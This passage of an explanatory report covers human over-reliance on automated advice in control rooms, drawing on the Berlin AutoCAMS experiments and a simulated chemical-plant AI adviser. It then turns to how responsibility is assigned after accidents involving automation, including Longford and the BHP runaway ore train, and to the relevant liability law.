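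Managers can dislike the alarms for their own reasons. The National Safety Council describes a Central American copper mine where camera alarms were unacceptably frequent. The mine considered even true alarms a problem, because stopping a truck partway through a trip disrupted production. The case study promotes a fatigue product from another company, which benefits if cameras look bad. Still, a mine that finds true alarms too disruptive may discourage drivers from stopping, and some drivers in the focus groups already didn't feel free to take a break when they needed one.

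Another criticism of cameras, noted in *Mineworker Fatigue*, is that monitoring usually detects fatigue that has already occurred and doesn't necessarily prevent it. CDC's *Fatigue Management for Haul Truck Drivers* (2014) describes a small US mine that instead limited weekly hours and made breaks and holidays compulsory. The mine reported less stress and greater attention to safety, though this is only its own account. A well-rested driver can still nod off at 3 am, but shorter hours reduce how often a camera has to detect someone falling asleep.

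## What do experiments show about over-reliance on automated advice?

To measure over-reliance, a laboratory in Berlin had engineering students run a simulated plant, deliberately gave them wrong advice, and counted how many followed it.

### A plant with a fallible adviser

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used AutoCAMS, a simulator of a space capsule's life-support plant. The plant automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Occasionally a valve sticks, leaks or blocks, or a sensor fails. A red master alarm then comes on, and the operator has to diagnose the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected system by hand. If the choice was wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator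 has to keep controlling the system by hand until they order the right repair.

An automated aid can supply the diagnosis as soon as the alarm comes on. The operator can check it by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, each of which stays visible for 10 seconds. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or rule out most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the operator also has to try control actions and watch what happens, because two faults can look alike. Meanwhile, the operator has two side jobs, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

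These experiments are closer to diagnosing a fault in a concentrator than to supervising haul trucks, because the operator diagnosing a fault has independent readings and enough time to look at them.

The first experiment had 56 students, none of whom had used the simulator before. They trained for a session of four and a half hours and passed a test. The researchers then split them at random into four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and each of the others had a different version:

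| Version | What the aid does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis aid | Names the fault | Plans and carries out the response |
| Advice aid | Also lists the right actions | Carries them out |
| Action aid | Also carries out the actions | Confirms the diagnosis and plan first |

The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The students then worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked without help in the first and last blocks. In the three middle blocks, the aid was right about all 18 regular faults. It then gave the wrong cause for an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

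### What the aid improved, and what happened when it was wrong

In the first block, the groups chose the right repair at the first attempt for 81 to 87 per cent of faults. Over three blocks with an aid, this rose to about 100 per cent, while the group without one averaged 91 per cent. The action aid improved speed and control the most.

| Version | Time to order the right repair | Time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
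|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis aid | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Advice aid | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Action aid | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

As expected, the action aid kept the oxygen steadier, since it did the controlling. The faster repair orders are harder to explain, because all three versions supplied the same diagnosis at the same moment. Students with the action aid accepted that diagnosis sooner, and on the hardest faults they also tended to skip the trial control actions needed to check it completely. Automating the control seems to have made students less thorough about checking the diagnosis, which was still their job.

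Students did much worse on one fault with an aid than without one. The aid was wrong about that fault, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid (43 per cent) followed it. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

The degree of automation made no detectable difference to these commission errors, but only two people separated the best group from the worst, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Earlier findings are mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which wrong information did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. They also cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used essentially the same life-support task and found that people checked more when the aid would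 act by itself unless they vetoed it. That aid always waited a fixed time for the veto, so nobody could speed things up by agreeing quickly, and this pause may have mattered more than the degree of automation.

### Going back to manual control

When the researchers took the aid away in the last block, the students diagnosed about as accurately as in the first block and somewhat faster, presumably because of practice.

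Students who had used the diagnosis or advice aid, however, had become considerably better at controlling the oxygen by hand since the first block, while those who had used the action aid had become slightly worse. Only the action aid had taken over the manual part of the work, so this fits Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the skills they stop using.

This evidence is weak, though. The result depends on pooling the two less automated groups and comparing them with the third, and it appeared in only one of the three performance measures. But the students had used the aid for just two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that the effect could be larger in a real plant, where it would have months or years to build up.

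### Four to fifteen wrong diagnoses

In two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 per cent in the other. These results, both from one laboratory, vary too widely for any single figure to be quoted as the rate of automation bias.

Suppose a plant's diagnostic aid diagnoses 1,000 faults and gets 20 wrong. At the rates above, operators would follow between 4 and 15 of the wrong diagnoses, or about 9 at the 43 per cent rate in the 2012 experiment.

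Even so, students would make fewer wrong repairs with the aid than without it. Working alone, they got about 9 per cent of faults wrong at the first attempt, which would be 90 in 1,000. The aid's wrong diagnoses could cause at most 20 wrong repairs, even if students followed all of them, and students made almost no mistakes when the aid was right. If the aid is wrong in a share $w$ of faults and people follow it in a share $f$ of those cases, over-reliance cancels the benefit only when $w \times f$ exceeds about 0.09. For that to happen, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five if $f$ is 43 per cent, or one time in eight if $f$ is 75 per cent.

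This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which could be badly misleading here. Machine-learning programs tend to go wrong on rare faults, some of which wreck equipment or kill people. Of the 20 faults the aid gets wrong, operators working alone might get 18 or 19 right if they did as well as the unaided students. With the aid, they would get at most 5 to 16 right. A plant could therefore make fewer wrong repairs overall and still be worse at handling its most dangerous faults. Whether that happens depends on which faults the aid gets wrong, and an average accuracy figure doesn't show this.

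The rates also describe only the first time the aid failed in the main experiment. People would follow wrong diagnoses less often if the aid gave 20 of them in a row.

### Three routes to a commission error

Failure to check explains 7 of the 18 cases in which students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. The simulator recorded every click, and the other 11 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong before they ordered the wrong repair.

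Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why people followed a wrong diagnosis, with 88 engineering students who all used the action aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid, and the researchers could identify three different reasons for the error from their answers. The pump examples in the table are invented.

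| Route | What it might look like with a pump | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Not checking | The planner accepts "worn bearing" without opening all the relevant readings | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | The planner opens every reading, but the one that doesn't fit fails to register | 4 |
| Discounting | The planner sees that a reading doesn't fit and goes with the program anyway | 1 |

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported the second experiment. Both papers describe the same 88 students, so they don't count as separate confirmation.

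Looking without seeing is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to establish. Three of the four students said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. They may never have taken in the number, or they may have taken it in, accepted the diagnosis, and then remembered the flow the diagnosis had led them to expect. Asking them afterwards can't fully distinguish between these possibilities. Poor recall is also an imperfect sign of inattention, since 4 of the 77 students who caught the error couldn't recall everything they had checked either.

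Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is. Still, it seems significant that only one student knowingly followed the automated advice against the evidence, because that is what people usually mean by "trusting the computer too much". Telling operators to be more sceptical might do little for someone who already opens every reading, which is one reason to examine the display as well as the operator. The result also limits what a company can learn from its control system logs, which can show that an operator opened the right screens but not whether the operator took in the information on them.

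### One failure changes how people check

The second experiment also tested the effect of experience. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one used as the test.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail in the session | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
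| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail once cut the students' error rate from 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. In the example of 20 wrong diagnoses, that would mean following about one of them instead of four. Every student had been warned beforehand that the aid was not perfect, but the warning evidently had less effect than seeing it fail. Training can use this by including deliberate failures.

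The number of correct diagnoses before the first wrong one made no detectable difference, although the researchers had expected a long run of success to make people careless. But 20 correct diagnoses take two hours, and an operator in a real plant might see thousands before a wrong one.

The early failure also affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Students who saw it still rated the aid as less trustworthy at the end of the first block, after five correct diagnoses. Their trust recovered after about 20, but their checking did not decline as it did so. Over the session, they opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 per cent among students who had not seen a failure. A survey of trust can therefore be a poor guide to what people do. The mineworkers in Pascoe's interviews, who gave autonomous trucks a median trust rating of 9 out of 10, may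 have been checking them carefully or hardly at all.

### Tired people checked more

In another AutoCAMS experiment, fewer students followed a wrong diagnosis when they were sleep-deprived, even though tired people seem likely to check less. Thirty-two engineering students each did one session during the day and another between 4 am and 8 am, after more than 20 hours awake. The first wrong diagnosis came towards the end of the second session, which was during the day for half of the students and at night for the other half. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who saw it at night.

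At night the students opened more of the necessary readings (97 per cent, against 92 per cent by day) and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. They appear to have known they were tired and made up for it. The extra care slowed their responses to the icon in the side task, and those who had been using the action aid had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working by hand.

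This result does not show that a tired control room is safe. The students knew they had been up all night, whereas the Chilean mineworkers in the study of mental fatigue often failed to notice their own fatigue. The students also had a fault to deal with every few minutes, but a controller near the end of a run of 12-hour shifts may have a quiet night with nothing to diagnose.

### A real AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

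The Berlin aid only followed a script, but for *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a working AI system. They tested it on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them master's students in chemical engineering. Twenty-five volunteers had the AI's advice and 23 did not.

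The system has two parts. The first is a probabilistic model, built largely from the physical equations of the plant. It looks for readings that contradict each other, such as a low nitrogen flow while the automatic control is supposedly keeping it high, and then for a fault that would explain the contradiction. For faults in the storage tank, it forecasts the next ten minutes, one minute at a time. It scores each possible action $a$ by its expected utility,

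$$EU(a) = \sum_j U(a, h_j)\,P(h_j \mid \text{readings}),$$

where $h_j$ are the possible states of the plant, $P$ is how likely each one is given the readings, and $U$ is how good or bad the result would be. The model recommends the action with the highest score.

The physical model gives its advice as a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The second part, a program trained by trial and error, is harder to explain. It narrows the range to a single figure, such as 5.6. If that figure falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range, so the program can't overrule the physical model.

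Each volunteer faced three faults. The table gives the average time volunteers took to switch the relevant control from automatic to manual after a fault began.

| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Reactor cooling problem, with an alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (difference not significant) |

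The original table gives no unit for the times, but they must be in seconds. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) lists durations in the simulator's logs in seconds, and each run lasted 15 to 18 minutes. In their analysis of the wider experiment, Amazu and colleagues measure times from the fault, which occurred 60 seconds into each run.

In the first two cases, volunteers with AI acted about three minutes sooner, which could matter a great deal when a tank is losing pressure. But in the first case, the standard deviation with AI was 131 seconds, larger than the average response time, so some people must have acted almost at once and others very late. The time until volunteers made the full correction fell significantly only in the second case.

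In the third case, alarms were arriving faster than anyone could deal with them. Help would be most welcome here, but the gain was also least certain. Nobody could fix the cooling problem from the control room, so the volunteer had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while someone dealt with the fault on site.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) found that the consequences for the plant at the end of the runs, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same with and without AI. The quicker reactions gave people more time, but they seem to have made little difference to the outcome in these runs.

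### Did the AI users understand less?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, volunteers rated their own awareness, and the two groups did not differ significantly. During the fault, a researcher asked three questions about what was happening and scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower overall on these questions. The researchers suspect that this group relied too much on the advice, while people working through the written procedures took longer but learned more about the situation.

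If that is right, it is worrying, because the people who understood less did not notice. But the two groups answered different questions. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording. People without AI had to say which alarm needed attention first and why an alarm had gone off, while people with AI had to say what the AI system was about and whether its suggestion was clear. The AI group was also questioned immediately after certain actions, and the other group mostly at set times. A lower score could partly reflect these differences in questions and timing.

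One of the three questions was the same for everybody. After the volunteers had acted, the researcher asked what they thought would now change in the plant, and why. This appears to be the item that Mietkiewicz and colleagues label "intervention", on which the AI group also scored significantly lower. That makes it harder to attribute all of the group's lower scores to the wording of the questions. This question also matters most for oversight, because someone who can't say what an action should do won't notice when it fails. The loss of awareness is probably real, but its size is unknown.

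The claim in the paper's abstract that the AI can reduce cognitive workload also needs care. On the standard questionnaire, the groups did not differ significantly in overall workload, mental demand or effort. The AI group's average heart rate was lower, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The AI group was also less frustrated, so it is fair to call the task less frustrating with the AI, which is a benefit in itself. The abstract of Abbas and colleagues has a more serious error, because it reports that awareness increased when their results show that it was lower.

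Abbas and colleagues also found that volunteers who followed the AI's suggested values more closely did better on the live awareness questions. One possible explanation is that two of the questions were about the AI's advice, which people following it could naturally answer. The higher scores may not mean that these volunteers understood more overall.

The volunteers were part of a larger experiment with 92 people in four groups, which also compared paper procedures with on-screen ones and tested different alarm displays. Amazu and colleagues report that when the nitrogen supply failed, the AI group rated the helpfulness of the written procedures 3.98 on average, compared with 4.57 in the group with paper procedures and colour-coded alarms. The AI group's ratings fell over the session, which the researchers interpret as a sign that its members came to rely on the AI instead. Perhaps they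 did, but ratings fell in every group during the hardest fault. Some AI users never opened the procedures, so it is unclear what they were rating.

None of these papers measures commission errors. Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's suggestions as the best available response and departures from them as a sign of poor performance, so a volunteer who copied every suggestion would have appeared to perform excellently. The Berlin experiments included wrong advice, but it came from a scripted adviser. The formaldehyde experiment used a real AI adviser without planned errors. An experiment would need both a real AI adviser and planned errors to measure how often people follow the mistakes of a system that a plant might install.

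### Would experienced operators do better?

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student. In the formaldehyde experiment, volunteers rated their familiarity with control rooms at about 2 out of 5. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are reasonably similar to the people who operate such systems, but they accept that a few hours in a laboratory can't reproduce years on the job.

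Experts may do better than students because checking is easier for someone who knows what the readings should be. A metallurgist with 20 years at one plant may see at once that a diagnosis makes no sense, while a student has to reason it out. Aviation research offers some support for this. Manzey and colleagues cite a study of pilots in which experts paid more attention to the relevant signs when something had failed, and more attention was associated with better decisions. Jamieson and Skraaning's disputed experiment with licensed nuclear crews also offers some support.

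But experts also over-rely on automated advice, as Parasuraman and Manzey's review found. The pilots in the icing experiment followed wrong advice even when they could feel that the aircraft was behaving differently. In another simulator study, pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong. This looks very similar to what the students did when they opened the readings without taking them in.

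Part of the disagreement may come from treating two kinds of experience as one. Knowing the plant well should help an operator catch a wrong diagnosis, but knowing the aid well could help or hurt. An operator who has seen the aid fail will probably check it more, as the Berlin students did. One who has watched it be right for three years may have stopped checking, and no experiment lasting an afternoon can test that. Operators in a real control room usually gain both kinds of experience together, so a simple comparison of novices with veterans would not separate their effects.

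The Berlin students also had different motives from real operators. They earned €70 or €150, depending on the experiment, and their mistakes could at worst cause a simulated oxygen shortage. A real operator has good reason to check because colleagues are near the equipment and a mistake would have to be explained. But the operator may also be under pressure to meet a production target and to explain to a supervisor why the mill has stopped. It isn't clear which pressure is stronger, and the balance may vary from shift to shift.

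For now, the student results are better evidence of how over-reliance happens than of how often it would happen in a mine. The percentages probably don't carry over to mines, but the routes to a commission error probably do, since at least one of them has also been found in pilots. The student results may become more relevant if, as Bainbridge expected, later generations of operators lack the manual experience of the first, because a newcomer with a few weeks of training and automated advice that is nearly always right is in much the same position as the students in Berlin.

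## Who is held responsible when a person and an algorithm err together?

Nobody was held accountable when a student in Berlin followed a wrong diagnosis, but after the same mistake in a real plant, an injured worker, a safety regulator and an insurer may all ask who was responsible, and each may mean something different by "responsible".

### One accident, four questions

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that "responsible" has several senses. A captain is responsible for a ship as part of the job, while a storm can be responsible for sinking it. After an industrial accident, it helps to ask separately who caused the harm, whose job it was to prevent it, who is legally liable and who deserves blame.

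Suppose a mining company hires a contractor to run its concentrator from a city control room. Optimising software recommends feeding the mill faster, but its ore data is an hour old and the mine has since switched to harder rock. The screen doesn't show the age of the data. The operator, who is looking after three plants, accepts the recommendation. The mill overfills, the automatic cut-out on the feed conveyor fails, and spilling rock injures a worker below.

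| Party | Part in causing the injury | Task | Likely source of liability | Blame would be fair if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accepted the recommendation | Judge each recommendation | Duty to take reasonable care, though the employer usually pays | The operator ignored a clear sign of overfilling |
| Supervisor | Told operators to accept advice unless they could disprove it | Make sure operators can refuse | Same as the operator | The supervisor knew of earlier bad advice |
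| Mining company | Did not connect live ore data | Provide a safe plant | Safety law, negligence | Managers knew about the delay and left it |
| Equipment maker | Supplied a faulty cut-out | Make a cut-out that works | Product liability | It hid test failures |
| Software supplier | Left the data's age off the screen | Warn users of the software's limits | Product liability, contract | It ignored complaints from other plants |
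| Remote operations contractor | Gave one operator three plants | Provide enough trained staff | Safety law, negligence, contract | It cut staff despite warnings |

All six helped cause the injury, so causation alone can't settle who deserves blame. Liability can't settle it either, because a company can owe compensation even if nobody there behaved badly, and the supervisor may deserve blame but pay nothing. Blame normally requires that someone knew, or should have known, what could go wrong and was able to act differently. Much of the philosophical debate about AI is about whether anyone still meets these conditions.

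### Does a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for what a machine does, or the manufacturer is if the machine doesn't work as specified. This is fair because they can predict its behaviour. But a machine that keeps changing its own rules as it learns can act in ways that neither of them could have predicted. Matthias thought it unjust to hold people responsible for behaviour they could not control, and unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

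*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises a later scheme by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that divides the responsibility gap into four kinds. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In both the moral and the public accountability gap, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

One reply is that companies choose to use these machines and remain responsible for that choice. Johnson (2015) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that complexity alone does not create a responsibility gap, and that whether one opens depends on human decisions about who must answer for a technology. Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI.

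The mill shows why the first reply is persuasive. Anyone who knew how the software worked could have predicted that it would give bad advice when its ore data was out of date, even though nobody could have predicted the particular feed rate it recommended at 2.10 pm. The company could have connected live data, set a tighter filling limit or left the software switched off. To be responsible for a risk, a company only needs to foresee the kind of error, and it can do that for most learning systems.

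This deals with tasks and liability better than with blame. If a company tests a model thoroughly, limits what it can do and watches it closely, the model might still fail in a way nobody had reason to expect. Nobody would deserve blame for that, just as nobody does when lightning strikes a haul truck. Saying that "the company" is responsible also doesn't identify which managers, if any, did something wrong.

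### The nearest human

Elish (2019) worried about the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, that people find someone to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over the technology absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of how this happens in aviation. Certification covers the autopilot but not how pilots interact with it, so if the autopilot works as certified, "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot".

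The same could easily happen in a plant. If the software met its specification and the operator clicked "accept", the click is the only event that looks like an error. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against adding a human as a way to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It also notes that operators may be afraid to override a system in case the system was right.

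Operators may not accept the blame. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. When a decision support system restricted participants to a single action, they felt less responsible if the drone crashed. They did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible, so they assigned less responsibility overall. They did have less control, so they may have been right about their own share. But a company that relies on operators' sense of responsibility as a safeguard will weaken it by restricting them to a single action.

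### Control as a condition of responsibility

Supporters of meaningful human control want to prevent both problems by designing systems so that someone can fairly be held responsible for what the systems do. The idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Tracking means the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to people's reasons for using it. Tracing means at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

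Having a person in the loop does not guarantee that a system meets either the tracking or the tracing condition. The mill software fails the tracking condition because it can't respond to a change of ore it has no data about. It meets the tracing condition only if someone at the supplier or the mine understood this limit and had the authority to deal with it. The operator does not meet that requirement because they couldn't see how old the data was.

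Whether a fleet controller meets the conditions for responsibility depends on the decision. It may be fair to blame a controller who hears that a ramp is wet and leaves it open, but not one who fails to stop a truck that is already sliding.

A company can, however, satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming an accountable manager, sending that person on a half-day course and changing nothing else. The conditions are useful only if somebody checks what the manager understands and whether they can stop the system.

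### Longford: a company blames its operator

The explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, on 25 September 1998 involved conventional automation. The plant opened in 1969 and used both air-driven controllers and computer control. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* describes how automatic controls and people together caused the accident.

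Overnight, an automatic control restricted the flow of liquid out of a tower because the liquid was too cold, and the level rose above the instrument's range. A valve that helped to warm the liquid had been faulty for at least ten days, so operators were operating its bypass by hand. At 7.30 am the panel operator, who did not know how high the level was, had the bypass closed, and the liquid became colder. The overflow probably disrupted another part of the plant, causing a low-flow switch to shut down the pumps that circulated hot oil.

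Without the hot oil, a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C, and its steel became brittle. After several attempts, staff apparently restarted the pumps at about 12.17 pm, and the hot oil cracked the cold vessel about eight minutes later. The escaping gas caught fire and exploded, killing two workers and injuring eight.

Hopkins (2003) reports in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* that Esso blamed the whole accident on operators' errors. The socialist news site WSWS reported in *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion* (1999) that the company's final submission to the Royal Commission singled out the panel operator, and that colleagues staged a sit-in to protest.

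The Royal Commission accepted that the operators had made mistakes but traced them to Esso. Neither the operators nor their supervisors knew that losing the hot oil was dangerous, because their training had not covered it and they had no current procedure for dealing with it. Esso had also planned a study of the plant's hazards but never carried it out, and it had moved its engineers from the site to Melbourne. The judge who later sentenced the company called the events "the responsibility of Esso; no one else".

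The judge also said that only one man at the plant, a fitter trained by the navy, knew of the danger. This may be slightly too strong, since a production coordinator told the coroner he had realised an impact could crack the vessel if it got too cold. But that is different from knowing that restarting the oil flow could crack it.

Hopkins warns that the causes an inquiry names depend partly on its purpose. He counts as a cause anything without which the accident would probably not have happened, and Longford had dozens, from the closed bypass to cost-cutting and weak regulation. Esso and the insurers chose causes that served their own interests, while the lawyer assisting the Commission concentrated on causes that managers could control. Hopkins thinks the Commissioners chose training and procedures as the "real causes" because these created legal liability most directly. Their conclusion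 isn't wrong for that reason, but it partly reflects the question they had to answer.

### The runaway ore train

On 5 November 2018, a loaded BHP ore train ran away in Western Australia with nobody on board. The automation involved was also conventional. BHP had added an electronic braking system to the train's ordinary air brakes, and a separate system was meant to stop a train that moved when it shouldn't or went too fast. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, reported its findings in *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

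At 3.38 am, a cable connector came apart near the front of the 268-wagon train. The electronic brakes automatically stopped the train on a downhill slope. The driver reported the fault, applied the locomotive's brake and left the cab to put on the wagons' handbrakes. He had not moved a handle that would have applied the air brakes as well. After 60 minutes, the electronic brakes on most of the wagons released as designed, and the train rolled away. It travelled about 91 km and reached 162 km/h before controllers deliberately derailed it, and nobody was hurt.

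BHP dismissed the driver before the ATSB published its preliminary findings. SBS's *Crew blundered in BHP runaway train drama* quotes BHP's explanation of "procedural non-compliance" by the driver, though the company also admitted "integration issues" with the brakes. A senior BHP manager said the train would not have rolled away if the driver had moved the handle.

The ATSB's findings support that statement, but they also support several others of the same kind.

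| Part of the system | What the ATSB found |
|---|---|
| Driver | Omitted one action. Was probably tired, on his sixth night shift in a row, but the ATSB could not conclude that this contributed |
| Procedure | Relied on memory. The driver had no copy in the cab, and nobody checked that he had completed each step |
| Instruction | Gave no reason for moving the handle. BHP had issued 13 instructions on such brake events in about three years, and a revision two days before the accident |
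| Electronic brakes | Released after 60 minutes by design. The driver said nobody had told him this |
| Train protection | Detected the movement and requested braking, but could not apply the air brakes |

Putting on all 268 handbrakes would have taken much longer than an hour, so preventing a runaway depended entirely on the driver remembering the handle. BHP later reviewed the runaway and 13 similar events, and found that drivers had omitted the same action in eight of the other 13. BHP selected these events, so they don't give a reliable error rate, but individual carelessness is a poor explanation when so many drivers miss the same step.

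The strongest argument for blaming the driver is that he had received the instruction and, three months earlier, had correctly answered a test question about this type of fault. But the question did not specifically mention securing the train, and he knew the automatic brakes were fully on and had no reason to think they would release. After a similar fault in March 2017, BHP staff had worked out that the brakes could release. They added the handle to the procedure but left this safeguard out of the company's main risk assessment.

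The brakes failed the tracking condition, one of the two conditions for meaningful human control, because they released regardless of the slope or whether anyone was on board. The people who understood this feature were in the company's offices, not in the cab. The driver was therefore in a moral crumple zone, even though he had made a real error.

Neither accident supports Matthias's argument. The 60-minute release was in a published industry standard, and a hazard study at Longford would almost certainly have identified the danger of losing the hot oil. The accidents don't refute his argument either, because neither system could learn.

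No tribunal decided whether BHP had treated the driver fairly, because the two sides reached a confidential settlement after he went to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal. The commission has ruled both for and against BHP in other cases. According to Carroll, an adviser at an employers' association, it ordered BHP Coal to reinstate a man whose vehicle had rolled over, because the company had not proved that his poor decisions caused the accident. Owner Driver's *FWC upholds driver dismissal over microsleep event* reports that the commission upheld the dismissal of a dump truck driver who had carried on for about 2 km after a microsleep. Such cases examine an employee's conduct and may reveal little about how a machine's design contributed.

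The news headline about the train instead blamed the maintenance crew, who came to help and put handbrakes on the wrong train. The ATSB found that the mistake made no difference to the runaway, because the crew would not have had time to put on enough brakes anyway.

### How the law divides responsibility

Safety law puts the main duty on companies, and an operator's mistake doesn't cancel it. A driver died at the Channar iron ore mine in Western Australia after his truck went out of control on a ramp. He had not applied the service brake, but WorkSafe WA's *Hamersley Iron fined after worker fatally injured* reports that the company knew about the danger of runaway trucks and that speed detectors on the ramp had been out of use since 2016. After Longford, prosecutors had to show that Esso had failed to do what was practicable to keep people safe, but did not have to prove negligence or intent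 to harm. Esso was convicted on 11 counts and fined A$2 million, according to Energy News Bulletin. Several companies can owe safety duties for the same work, so hiring a remote operations contractor does not remove the mine's own duty.

To win compensation for negligence, an injured person must usually show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. An employer normally pays for an employee's negligence at work, which is one reason people rarely sue operators personally. In many countries, injured workers can also claim compensation from their employer's insurance without proving that anyone was at fault.

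Whether a duty of care exists can depend on who was harmed and how. A judge awarded between A$20,000 and A$150,000 each to Esso staff and relatives with post-traumatic stress. A malting business won A$1.1 million for a ten-day halt in production, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Esso payouts could top $1 billion*. But in a separate case, Energy News Bulletin reported, the court found that Esso had not been negligent towards tens of thousands of gas customers who lost money. Esso had argued that it had no contract with them.

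Product liability applies to manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Several of its rules matter for AI in heavy industry:

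- The maker of a defective component, such as the software in a truck, can be liable along with the maker of the whole machine.
- A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a mine that trains its own model could be liable as one.
- Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.
- A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because somebody else also contributed to the damage. It may owe less if the injured person was partly at fault.

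Under this rule, the software supplier in the invented accident could not pay the injured worker less by blaming the operator who clicked "accept". The rule therefore counters the moral crumple zone. But if the operator had been injured, the supplier could argue that the operator was at fault for accepting the advice.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes, so the mining company can't use it to recover the cost of a wrecked mill. Older systems generally stay under the 1985 rules unless they change substantially through an update or their own learning. The directive also doesn't apply to accidents in Australia, where both Longford and the runaway happened.

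The mining company's own losses depend mostly on its contracts. Suppose a court awards the injured worker $1 million and assigns half of the responsibility to the mining company, 30 per cent to the software supplier and 20 per cent to the contractor. If the mining company pays the worker first, it could expect to get $500,000 back from the other two. But if its software contract caps the supplier's liability at $100,000, it gets back only $300,000 and bears $700,000 itself, although its share of the responsibility is still half.

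Contracts and ownership can also keep a company out of an inquiry's findings. BHP was Esso's partner at Longford but told the Royal Commission that Esso ran the plant. The Commission made no adverse finding against BHP, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999).

### What the records have to contain

Without good records, blame tends to fall on whoever's actions left the clearest trace. The runaway train's recorder showed exactly where the driver had left the brake handle. But BHP could not produce documents showing it had assessed the risks when it changed the procedure, or the sheet supervisors used to brief drivers about the change. The ATSB also couldn't determine why BHP had missed the problem when it introduced the brakes. As a result, nobody could fully explain what had gone wrong in the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe this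 kind of accountability gap, though here it was caused by missing paperwork rather than machine learning.

At Longford, the computer recorded data from only about 30 per cent of the plant's instruments, and some of the paper charts were unreliable. Investigators never established exactly why liquid had flooded part of the plant. One operator said he had got an oil pump running at about 9.28 am, but the charts showed no sign of it.

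For a system that gives advice, a useful record would answer these questions:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
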